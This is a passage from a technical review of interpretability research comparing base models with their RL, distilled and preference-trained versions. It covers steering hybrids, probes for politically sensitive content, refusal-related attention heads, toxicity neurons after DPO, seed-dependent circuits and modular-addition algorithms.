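Venhoff and colleagues used ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B to test whether each part of the hybrid was necessary. The complete hybrids recovered an average of about 77% of the gap across MATH500 and GSM8K.

| Change to the hybrid | Recovery |
|---|---|
| A random type of step instead of the selected one | 20% to 28% |
| Random directions instead of the learned vectors | −28% and −13% |
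| Random directions and random types, with only the learned strengths kept | −8% and −1% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

These controls show that the benefit depends on the learned directions and on using the right one at the right time. They do not show that the base model supplied the ability, because every version of the hybrid that achieved high recovery still relied on the reasoning model.

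The reasoning model can help the hybrid in two ways. The vectors were trained on the reasoning model's tokens, so they may carry some of what it learned. The reasoning model also processes the hybrid's answer as it is generated, and each disagreement indicates that the base model is about to do something the reasoning model would not. In one example, the hybrid built from ORZ-32B first reaches a wrong answer of 1, writes that this seems too low, and then finds the correct answer, 17. The base model alone fails on this problem. Recognizing that 1 is too low may have been the hardest part, and we can't tell which of the two models was responsible for it.

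The small number of interventions does not rule out a large transfer of ability, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few steered tokens, with so few vectors, cannot contain enough information to produce right answers. If 30 tokens of a 500-token answer are steered and the hybrid chooses among ten vectors each time, there are 10^30 possible sequences of choices. There is no sign, however, that the hybrid uses these choices to encode the answer.

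In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with its RL version. They replaced the base model's token with the RL model's wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The RL model scored 19.3%, so the replacements recovered 90.5% of the gain.

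Zhang and colleagues then looked for simpler explanations. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Accuracy rose to 14.7% when the base model also used its own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. Most of the remaining gain therefore required the RL model's choice of token, not just knowledge of where to intervene.

Findings by Zhang and colleagues challenge the claim that reasoning models mainly learn "when". They found that the base model's confidence is a good guide to where RL changes the predictions most, but choosing the right token there is harder. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were words that open an answer or mark a pause, such as "Wait". A rule that inserted "Wait" at likely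 places lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

The two experiments used different models and problems, and Venhoff's vectors specify a kind of step as well as a time. The fixed rule was crude, so its failure does not show that timing is unimportant. Zhang and colleagues propose a sharper test: keeping only the RL model's reflective words, in the positions where that model produced them, and comparing the results with those of a rule that inserts such words equally often.

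Another useful test would be to choose when to steer using a small classifier trained on the base model's activations. If recovery stayed high, the reasoning model would not be needed to make that choice during the answer. The vectors could still contain something learned from the reasoning model, so researchers would also need to test vectors trained on the base model's own correct solutions.

### What low recovery can mean

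A low score is even harder to interpret, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Either distillation changed the mechanisms or the method failed to find suitable vectors for mechanisms that already existed.

Some details suggest a weakness in how the hybrid was built. On MATH500, 82% of the interventions in the hybrid for R1-Distill-14B were for restating the problem and 17% were for one other type of step, so it relied almost entirely on two vectors. Distilled models may also differ from their base models in ways that depend closely on context, which a fixed vector can't reproduce even if the base model has the right components.

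Recovery was generally higher for the larger distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models have already learned more of the mechanisms in the training data. Larger models might also be easier to steer.

The distilled models imitated another model while the RL models learned from their own attempts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the source of the answers. Testing a model trained with SFT on its own correct answers would help. High recovery would suggest that the teacher's unfamiliar answers cause the problem, while low recovery would suggest that the cause is SFT itself or how the reconstruction method handles it.

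### Eliciting reasoning without the RL model

The best evidence that base models already have much of the necessary ability comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's answer, without using the RL model while the base model answered. When Olmo-3-7B's answers began with a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL version. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its RL version.

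The researchers listed openings that the base model was already likely to write and chose the one that led to the most agreement among its sampled answers, without using the RL models or the correct answers. RL also made these openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the base and RL models differed most in their first two tokens and little after that.

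A fixed opening changes only the text that later tokens can attend to, so most of the gain from RL in these models could come from routing. RL must still have changed some weights to make the opening more likely.

Wang and colleagues also found out why the openings work. Olmo's training data before RL included synthetic examples of reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". When the researchers retrained the model with "chicken" in place of "okay", starting an answer with "Chicken" gave an accuracy of 37.2% instead of 2.4%. So the base model had already learned from examples how to reason before RL began. RL added little to this model, but it might add more to one without this training.

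The opening had a smaller effect in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain from RL. Their model was smaller and had a much lower limit on answer length, and they tested it only on AIME problems. These differences may explain the gap, but no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

### The same contrast in tokens and features

Two other comparisons found that RL changes less than SFT. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of its fine-tuned versions. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change under one RL method, and more than 98% under another, while SFT changed many more positions. Even where RL had changed the predictions substantially, the RL-trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three.

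These few changes had a large effect on accuracy. Inserting about 38 tokens from one of the RL models into each of the base model's answers raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the RL model's own level. Inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of that RL model's answers reduced accuracy to the base model's level. But similar outputs do not prove similar mechanisms, since a new component could produce a small change in ranking as easily as new routing could.

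In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the features directly. They trained SFT and RL versions of two Qwen base models on the same dataset, which removes one problem with Venhoff's comparison. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made smaller changes and kept most of the base model's features. They then identified features that were more active in the RL model on questions that only the RL model answered correctly. Disabling these features made the RL model worse on a range of tasks. Amplifying them improved the base model, so the base model could already make use of them.

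The count of specialised features is less reliable, because Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder with a penalty that can make shared features look exclusive to one model. If SFT strengthened existing features more than RL did, the penalty could have made more of those features look new after SFT. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used BatchTopK in its comparison to avoid this problem.

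Some results suggest that RL can add new features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) found that, in a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with RL to use tools, one feature exclusive to that version was enough to produce the maximum steering effect. As with chat training, though, it could be an old feature with a new trigger.

The task probably matters as well. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counted a gain as a new capability only if the RL model could solve problems that the base model failed in 128 attempts. Such gains appeared only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Most of the evidence for reuse comes from mathematics, where we would expect RL to add the least because the pretraining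 of these base models covered it heavily.

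## Models that recognise the same content but respond differently

A model can represent information about a prompt without that information affecting its response. Suppose two models receive a question about a politically sensitive event, and one answers it while the other changes the subject. Perhaps only the second model represents the event as sensitive. Or both models may represent it as sensitive, but this changes the response only in the second.

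Here, a model "recognises" sensitive content only in the sense that its activations contain information about whether a prompt is sensitive. Researchers test for this with linear probes. A probe takes a model's activations x on a prompt, computes w·x + b using values of w and b learned in training, and labels the prompt sensitive if the result is above zero. If probes succeed on both models, both contain the information, so the difference in their responses probably arises from how they process it afterwards. A probe cannot show whether a model uses the information, so researchers also change the information inside the model and see whether the response changes.

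### Why a perfect probe score can mean nothing

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts, half about subjects politically sensitive in China and half matched questions about other subjects. The probes classified all 48 correctly at every layer tested in all nine models. But in Qwen3-8B, probes also matched all 48 labels at nearly every layer after Frank had shuffled the labels at random.

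This happens because the probe is fitted to only 48 prompts, each with 4,096 activations. In a smaller example, three prompts have activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The weights w = (1, −1, 1) label the first and third prompts sensitive, while w = (−1, −1, 1) labels only the third. Some choice of w fits each of the eight possible labellings. Any labelling of the 48 prompts can be fitted in the same way, unless one prompt's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore almost no evidence about the model. Frank's probes also reached 100% when separating questions about food from questions about technology.

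Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, the level of guessing, when tested on new prompts. But even with new prompts, a probe can still succeed by detecting Tibet if questions about Tibet appear in both the training and test sets. Frank therefore trained each probe on five subjects, such as Tibet, Hong Kong and Covid, and tested it on a sixth.

Probes in other fields have the same weaknesses. *ChronoLens* (2026) measures a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of the same probe trained on shuffled labels. Its probes for types of speech act were right 95% to 97% of the time, but their selectivity was only 0.05 to 0.21, because one type made up most of the examples. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that estimated how well language learners write beat a simple baseline by 0.141 on texts from familiar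 collections but by only 0.043 on texts from new ones. The paper attributes the difference to cues such as topic and language.

### Four models and the same political questions

Frank also asked models sensitive questions in Chinese, and human raters classified 32 answers from each of four models. An answer could belong to more than one category.

| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out subjects | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
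|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The probes do almost equally well on all four models, but Qwen's answers are mostly propaganda and GLM's are mostly accurate. Two raters agreed well about propaganda but less well about evasion, so the contrast between Qwen and GLM is more reliable than the figure for Phi's evasions. Frank also intervened on the recognised direction in four models, which changed their responses in ways that differed between models.

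Frank concludes that recognition is easy to find in any of these models, and that each developer's training determines how the model responds to what it recognises. Frank calls the step from recognition to response "routing" but infers it from behaviour, so the term covers changes to components as well as changes to the connections between them.

A comparison within one model is easier to interpret. GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including those about Tiananmen, but refused some questions on the same subject in Chinese. The weights, and therefore the components, were the same in both cases, so the language of the prompt must have changed what information reached the components.

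The near-equal probe scores warrant caution. Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Averaged over a fixed range of middle and later layers, accuracy was only 78.8% for GLM-4 and 83.3% for Phi. The number of prompts was also small. The paper describes test groups of two to eight prompts, although the 94% it reports for one group is only possible with at least 16.

All the sensitive prompts concern China or its ruling party, and the controls do not. A probe could therefore pass the test on a new subject by detecting that a question is about China rather than that it is sensitive. The probes and the human ratings also used different sets of prompts, so the table does not show that a model recognised the particular questions it evaded.

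Differences in behaviour also need checking, because they can shrink when more prompts are tested. In a larger survey, Frank compared how often models censored sensitive questions about China and similar questions about Western countries. The gap for Kimi-K2 fell from 88 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind to 9 points with 32.

### What equal probe scores leave open

Equally accurate probes do not show that two models share any components, which is the main limit of this evidence. Suppose that, on sensitive prompts, an attention head in model A writes (1, 0) to the residual stream, while an MLP block in model B writes (0, 1). Researchers train a separate probe for each model, so one probe learns the weights (1, 0) and the other learns (0, 1). Both score 100%, although different kinds of component supplied the information. Later components may also use the information differently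 or ignore it.

Comparing directions does not help when the models come from different developers. Frank found that the direction for political sensitivity in Qwen3-8B was almost perpendicular to the one in GLM-4-9B (cosine 0.004), and that transferring the Qwen direction to GLM had no clear effect. Frank takes this as a sign that the two models learned independent representations.

But the coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary, so the same representation could lie along different directions in the two models. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in magnitude. We would therefore expect this result whether or not the two models represent sensitivity in the same way. Separately trained models also have no one-to-one matching of heads, so researchers have to compare what the parts do.

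### From a probe to an intervention

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) began with differences between models from six developers. One set of 100 requests conflicted mildly with common values, such as by asking for a message with an unkind premise. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to 60 of them with a clarifying question and Llama-3.3-70B to 42. The other four models each did so at most five times.

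Only Llama's weights were suitable for the next step, so Jalal-Kamali investigated why Llama sometimes asks and sometimes answers. A probe on its activations just before the response predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 (chance is 0.5). The same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses, reached 0.72. Much of the first probe's accuracy may therefore have come from detecting how ambiguous the requests were, which the small model also represents.

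To find out whether Llama uses this information, Jalal-Kamali calculated the average difference between its activations on the two kinds of request. Adding this difference at a middle layer raised the share of clarifying questions on 50 test requests from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. Removing the direction of this difference from every layer cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9, and from 23 to 5 in a second test with the training and test requests exchanged. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

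This is strong evidence that the direction affects Llama's choice, but it explains why Llama responds differently to different requests, not why models differ from each other. GPT-5 rarely asked a clarifying question. It may not detect the ambiguity, or it may detect it and answer anyway. Finding out which would require running the same tests on GPT-5.

### The search for a gate

Intervening on the whole residual stream does not show which components turn recognition into a response. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for these components in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that tend to produce refusals and matched prompts that do not. Frank proposes that a "gate" head in the middle layers starts the process and that later "amplifier" heads strengthen it.

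Heads are usually ranked by their direct contribution to the output. For refusals, this is how much each head's output raises the logits of typical refusal words relative to that of the first word of an ordinary answer. A gate can score low on this measure even when its total effect is large. Suppose it adds nothing to the refusal words directly but writes a signal that two later heads read, and each of these adds 2. The direct contributions are 0, 2 and 2, so the gate ranks last. But removing the gate also removes the other two contributions, so its total effect is 4.

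In Qwen3-8B, the proposed gate ranked only 149th of 1,152 heads on 24 pairs of prompts, and 292nd on 120 pairs. Frank found it by exchanging activations between the two prompts in each pair. The score was how improbable the model found the answer to the ordinary prompt, and the baseline was the gap in this score between the two prompts. Frank then ran two tests on each candidate head:

- **Necessity.** The model runs on the sensitive prompt, but the head's activation comes from the ordinary one. The result is the percentage by which the gap shrinks.
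- **Sufficiency.** The model runs on the ordinary prompt, but the head's activation comes from the sensitive one. The result is the percentage of the gap that this produces.

The last column of the table shows how many of the later heads tested contributed less to the refusal words after Frank removed the gate.

| Model | Layer of gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
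| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects are small, but the result in Qwen is unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measurements 10,000 times, and no flipped set gave as strong a result. The gate's attention in Qwen also fits the proposal. It focuses on the sensitive word in a prompt, or on punctuation if there is no such word, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens.

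However, Frank ran the exchange on only ten of Qwen's heads, chosen with an earlier intervention. The gate is the best of those ten, but the search could have missed a more important head elsewhere. We also learn little from the search about the MLP blocks, which account for about 23% of the direct contribution to the refusal words.

Removing the gate barely changed what the models wrote. In Phi, human raters counted 32 refusals in 33 answers without the gate and 33 in 33 with it. An automated check found 30 in 30 both times. Other heads may have compensated, as often happens after ablation. Even so, the word "gate" suggests more control over the response than these results support.

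All three models seem to have a middle-layer head that influences later heads, but Frank does not claim that it is the same head in each. Nine other models have candidate heads for this role, though Frank did not test whether later heads depend on them.

### One probe for a base model and its successors

A base model and its fine-tuned version are easier to compare because they start with the same coordinates. Researchers can train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) did this for four base models and two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

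The probes had to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos measured their success with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random safe one. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. The best classifier that saw only the text of the requests had an AUC of 0.73.

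Training had nevertheless turned the direction from the average safe request to the average harmful one by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe can still work after such a turn because it measures activations along only one line. In the simplest case, a turn of 30 degrees leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups along that line. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from the angles, so part of the turn was probably in directions that the probes don't measure. Directions unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts, which suggests a general effect of distillation.

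Three of the distilled models are among those whose reasoning Venhoff and colleagues could barely reproduce by steering the base models. So even heavy retraining can leave some of a model's information in nearly the same place.

It is less clear exactly what the probes detect. On requests from another source, their AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text alone, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos did not measure how the models responded to any of the requests, so the study covers only recognition.

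### Toxic neurons before and after training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how GPT-2 medium recognises and responds to toxic language before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred text was non-toxic.

Lee and colleagues looked for toxicity in single MLP neurons. Each neuron i has a vector k that determines what it responds to and a vector v that it writes to the residual stream x:

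MLP output = sum over neurons i of σ(k(i)·x) × v(i)

They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then selected the 128 neurons whose v vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed these neurons. The cosine similarity between every set of weights before and after training was above 0.99, so the neurons could still write toxic content, but they were less active on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had shifted the residual stream so that it bypassed the toxic neurons.

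They traced the shift to small changes in many earlier neurons. The v vectors of those neurons had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the stream. This happened because an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If its activation is −0.1 and its v moves by −0.02 in some direction, its contribution in that direction rises by 0.002, so a thousand such neurons add 2.

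On this account, the toxic neurons are unchanged but receive different input, so the two models differ in routing with respect to these neurons. Small weight changes in other components cause the new routing.

### A change spread across half the neurons

The toxic neurons are less active after DPO, but this does not prove that their lower activity caused the drop in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by bypassing these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

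| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, with the highest share in GPT-2 medium, the model that Lee and colleagues had used. Their measurements of the neurons remain valid, but the bypass explains only a small part of the reduction.

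Yang and colleagues found small shifts in activation throughout the MLP blocks. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more. They sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether a neuron's v points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active, and those pointing away became more active. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reproduced most of the reduction in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models.

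Together, the four groups contain every neuron whose toxic contribution fell, which is more than half of all MLP neurons, and exclude every neuron whose contribution rose. It is therefore not surprising that changing only the neurons in these groups works as well as DPO or better. The experiment is good evidence that the change is spread across many neurons, but it does not show that the model is organised into these four groups.

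Copying activations also doesn't show what causes the shifts, because a copied activation reflects both the neuron's own k and its input. Swapping k and the input separately could distinguish their effects, but the changes are so small and occur in so many neurons that a list of "changed components" might include nearly the whole network.

### Later work on preference training

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also treats toxicity as distributed. It first adapted an existing unlearning method to remove toxicity, but this worked poorly, so it switched to a method that acts on several layers.

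*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reached a different conclusion about preferences in general. Copying activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into its base model had the most effect in the middle layers. The experiment used only one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers, and it does not show which weights produced the effect. A regression meant to confirm the result singled out layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger differences between the models at that layer were associated with smaller gains.

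The training method may matter as much as the behaviour. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared refusals in models with the same bases but different post-training. According to Tsatsos's summary, it found that some methods produce a distinct mechanism for refusal.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-training methods to three instruction-tuned models of three to four billion parameters. They used general preferences, not toxicity, and trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Two of the methods made the probes more accurate and two had little effect. DPO made them less accurate in the Llama and Qwen models, where it had rotated features that the original and trained models share. They also found that the same method could have different effects in different model families.

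The models with less accurate probes did not give worse answers. Average scores on a conversation test rose slightly after DPO, from 6.33 to 6.45 out of 10 for the Llama model and from 7.35 to 7.39 for the Qwen model. A linear probe's accuracy at recognising good answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a model writes them.

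## Models trained separately on the same task

Two models trained in the same way on the same data can still behave differently, because the random seed of each run determines the order of the examples and the initial values of any weights that start out random.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

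The copies differed much more on HANS, a test set designed to detect models that use shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that predicts implication whenever the words match will get this wrong. The copies' accuracy on such swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 follow-up, cites evidence that the copies that rely on matching words lie in a different low-loss region of weight space from the copies that perform better. The two groups' weights therefore differ systematically, but this does not show which components differ.

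### Nine heads in every subnetwork

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for an explanation inside a single fine-tuned BERT. The model might have contained two competing subnetworks, one for the shortcut and one for grammar. In that case, the subnetworks should share few components, and the model should need fewer components once the better subnetwork dominated.

Bhaskar and colleagues searched for subnetworks using learned masks, as Rojas Nunez and colleagues did, but masked MLP blocks as well as attention heads and replaced each removed component's output with its average over the training data. The search removed a set share of the components while keeping the predictions close to the full model's. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it with 12 random seeds at each of two pruning levels.

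With half of the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary examples, but they failed on different parts of HANS. One scored 41.4% on swapped sentences and 18.0% on sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the actor ran. Another scored 19.5% on the first type and 50.2% on the second. With 70% of the components removed, nearly all the subnetworks failed on almost every type of HANS sentence tested.

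Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork at both levels. Some overlap was likely because every search imitated the same model, but this result is still evidence against the idea of separate subnetworks. The number of components needed to match the full model on HANS also rose during training, whereas the competing explanation predicted that it would fall. The same nine heads were already present just before the model began to improve on HANS.

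Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences. If these heads cause the shortcut, removing them should improve performance on HANS, but removing three of the nine made the model much worse.

| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Swapped sentences | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
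| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Three of the nine heads | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the nine heads compute simple features, such as which words match, and that other heads use these features to handle grammar. The answer to the question of components or routing is therefore mixed, because the subnetworks share a core, but handling grammar takes additional heads as well as information from the core. The ablations support this dependence on the core but don't show which heads use its output.

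All these subnetworks came from one model, so the study does not show that McCoy's 100 copies differ in the same way. A direct test would put the additional heads from a copy that does well on HANS into one that does badly. This is feasible because the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so each head has an obvious counterpart in every other copy.

### When position no longer identifies a component

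Models that start from different random weights have no such counterparts. Suppose model A has two neurons and computes

output = 3 × max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

In model A, neuron 1 computes max(0, x) and neuron 2 computes max(0, −x). Model B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with their output weights swapped to match. For x = 2, both models output 6. But ablating neuron 1 lowers A's output to 0 and leaves B's at 6, so someone comparing neurons by position would wrongly conclude that the models use different components.

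Grafting by position also fails, even though the two models compute exactly the same function. If we copy the input weight of B's neuron 1 into A's neuron 1, both of A's neurons compute max(0, −x), and the output for x = 2 falls to 0.

Attention heads within a layer can also be reordered without any effect, because they all read the same residual stream and add their outputs to it. Other transformations of the weights, including some rotations, also leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes ways to blend the weights of separately trained GPT-2 models with little or no loss of performance, but this required rotations and other transformations as well as reordering.

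*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained with different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. If so, probes and steering vectors should transfer between models once researchers find the rotation and correct for it. Without that correction, directions for the same feature may look unrelated, as those for political sensitivity did in Qwen and GLM.

Researchers therefore have to match components by role. For an attention head, this means comparing what it attends to, what it writes, and which later components depend on it.

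### Roles that move from one head to another

A head's position can be a misleading guide to its function, even within a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of pretraining in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began copying the correct name in the Mary-and-John sentences after about 4 billion tokens. At about 30 billion, it suddenly stopped and other heads took over the copying.

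To find out whether the procedure had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues divided it into three steps. Early heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads pass this information on, and final heads copy the correct name or lower the score of the wrong one. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads in each role by their behaviour and by the effect of ablating them. They then measured the importance of each step:

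importance = effect of ablating the heads in that role / effect of ablating every head that could affect the same target

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final heads. They stayed stable while individual heads changed roles, and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Someone comparing components by position would therefore have found new ones, even though the procedure had stayed much the same.

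The researchers looked for the same roles at every checkpoint, which weakens this evidence. A score of 50% also means that other heads could be doing something different. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no heads that specialise in detecting duplicate words, unlike those in the larger models. The study tested the stability of only this procedure, in one model family, and did not compare seeds.

### The same model trained ten times

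*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared Pythia runs with different seeds and found that heads that attend to the previous token emerge after about 1,000 training steps in these runs, but at different positions in the model.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in their seed. They took pairs of Mary-and-John prompts with different right answers and patched the outputs of selected heads at the last token from one prompt into the other. They looked for the smallest set of heads for which patching made the model switch to the other prompt's answer on more than 90% of pairs.

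All ten models answered 91% to 99% of the original prompts correctly. A single head was enough to reach the 90% cut-off in two models, four needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest set found in the last model had five. The cut-off cannot explain all of this variation, since the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of pairs in one model and 23.6% in another.

Testing too few prompts can create false differences. He et al. checked 855 false claims that one fewer head would be enough. The usual estimate accepted these claims 12% of the time with 100 sampled prompts and 3.1% of the time with 2,000.

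The number of heads is also weak evidence about the procedure. One model may copy names with a single head while another uses three. Or the selected heads may belong to different steps, since inhibition heads and copying heads both write at the last token. Running Tigges and colleagues' tests for each role on all ten models would help distinguish these possibilities.

The differences between seeds may not be permanent either. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set found grew from one head to five, with several reversals. The size of the set therefore varied as much within this run as between the ten finished models.

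Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads without choosing a task. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 designs, using 50 seeds for most designs and five for the largest. They recorded each head's attention patterns on a set of prompts and found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs. They defined a head's stability as its average similarity to these matches.

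In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Other designs, especially deeper ones, also had their least stable heads in the middle layers. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that limits the growth of weights, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no effect on performance. So how similar the heads are across separate runs depends partly on the optimiser.

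Part of the dip may come from the matching method. Heads within an early or late layer tend to resemble one another, so almost any of them will have a good match, whereas heads in the middle layers differ more. The matching also does not account for what information the heads move. Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

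### The clock and the pizza

A dispute about much smaller networks shows that the answer can depend on the level of description. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Many of the networks placed each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing between numbers.

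Earlier research had found networks that add the two angles, a procedure known as the clock. This requires multiplication, which attention can provide:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

The clock gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues described another procedure, the pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two points. The answer depends on which "slice" of the circle contains the midpoint, and an MLP block can work this out using absolute values. The score becomes

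|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The new factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks reduce such errors by combining several circles with different spacings.

In one network, Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it read both numbers equally. When they kept only one of the network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. A network with ordinary learned attention behaved more like a clock. As they gradually mixed learned attention into the fixed pattern, networks shifted from pizza to clock, and some in between may have been hybrids. About two thirds of the successful one-layer networks did not arrange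 the numbers in circles.

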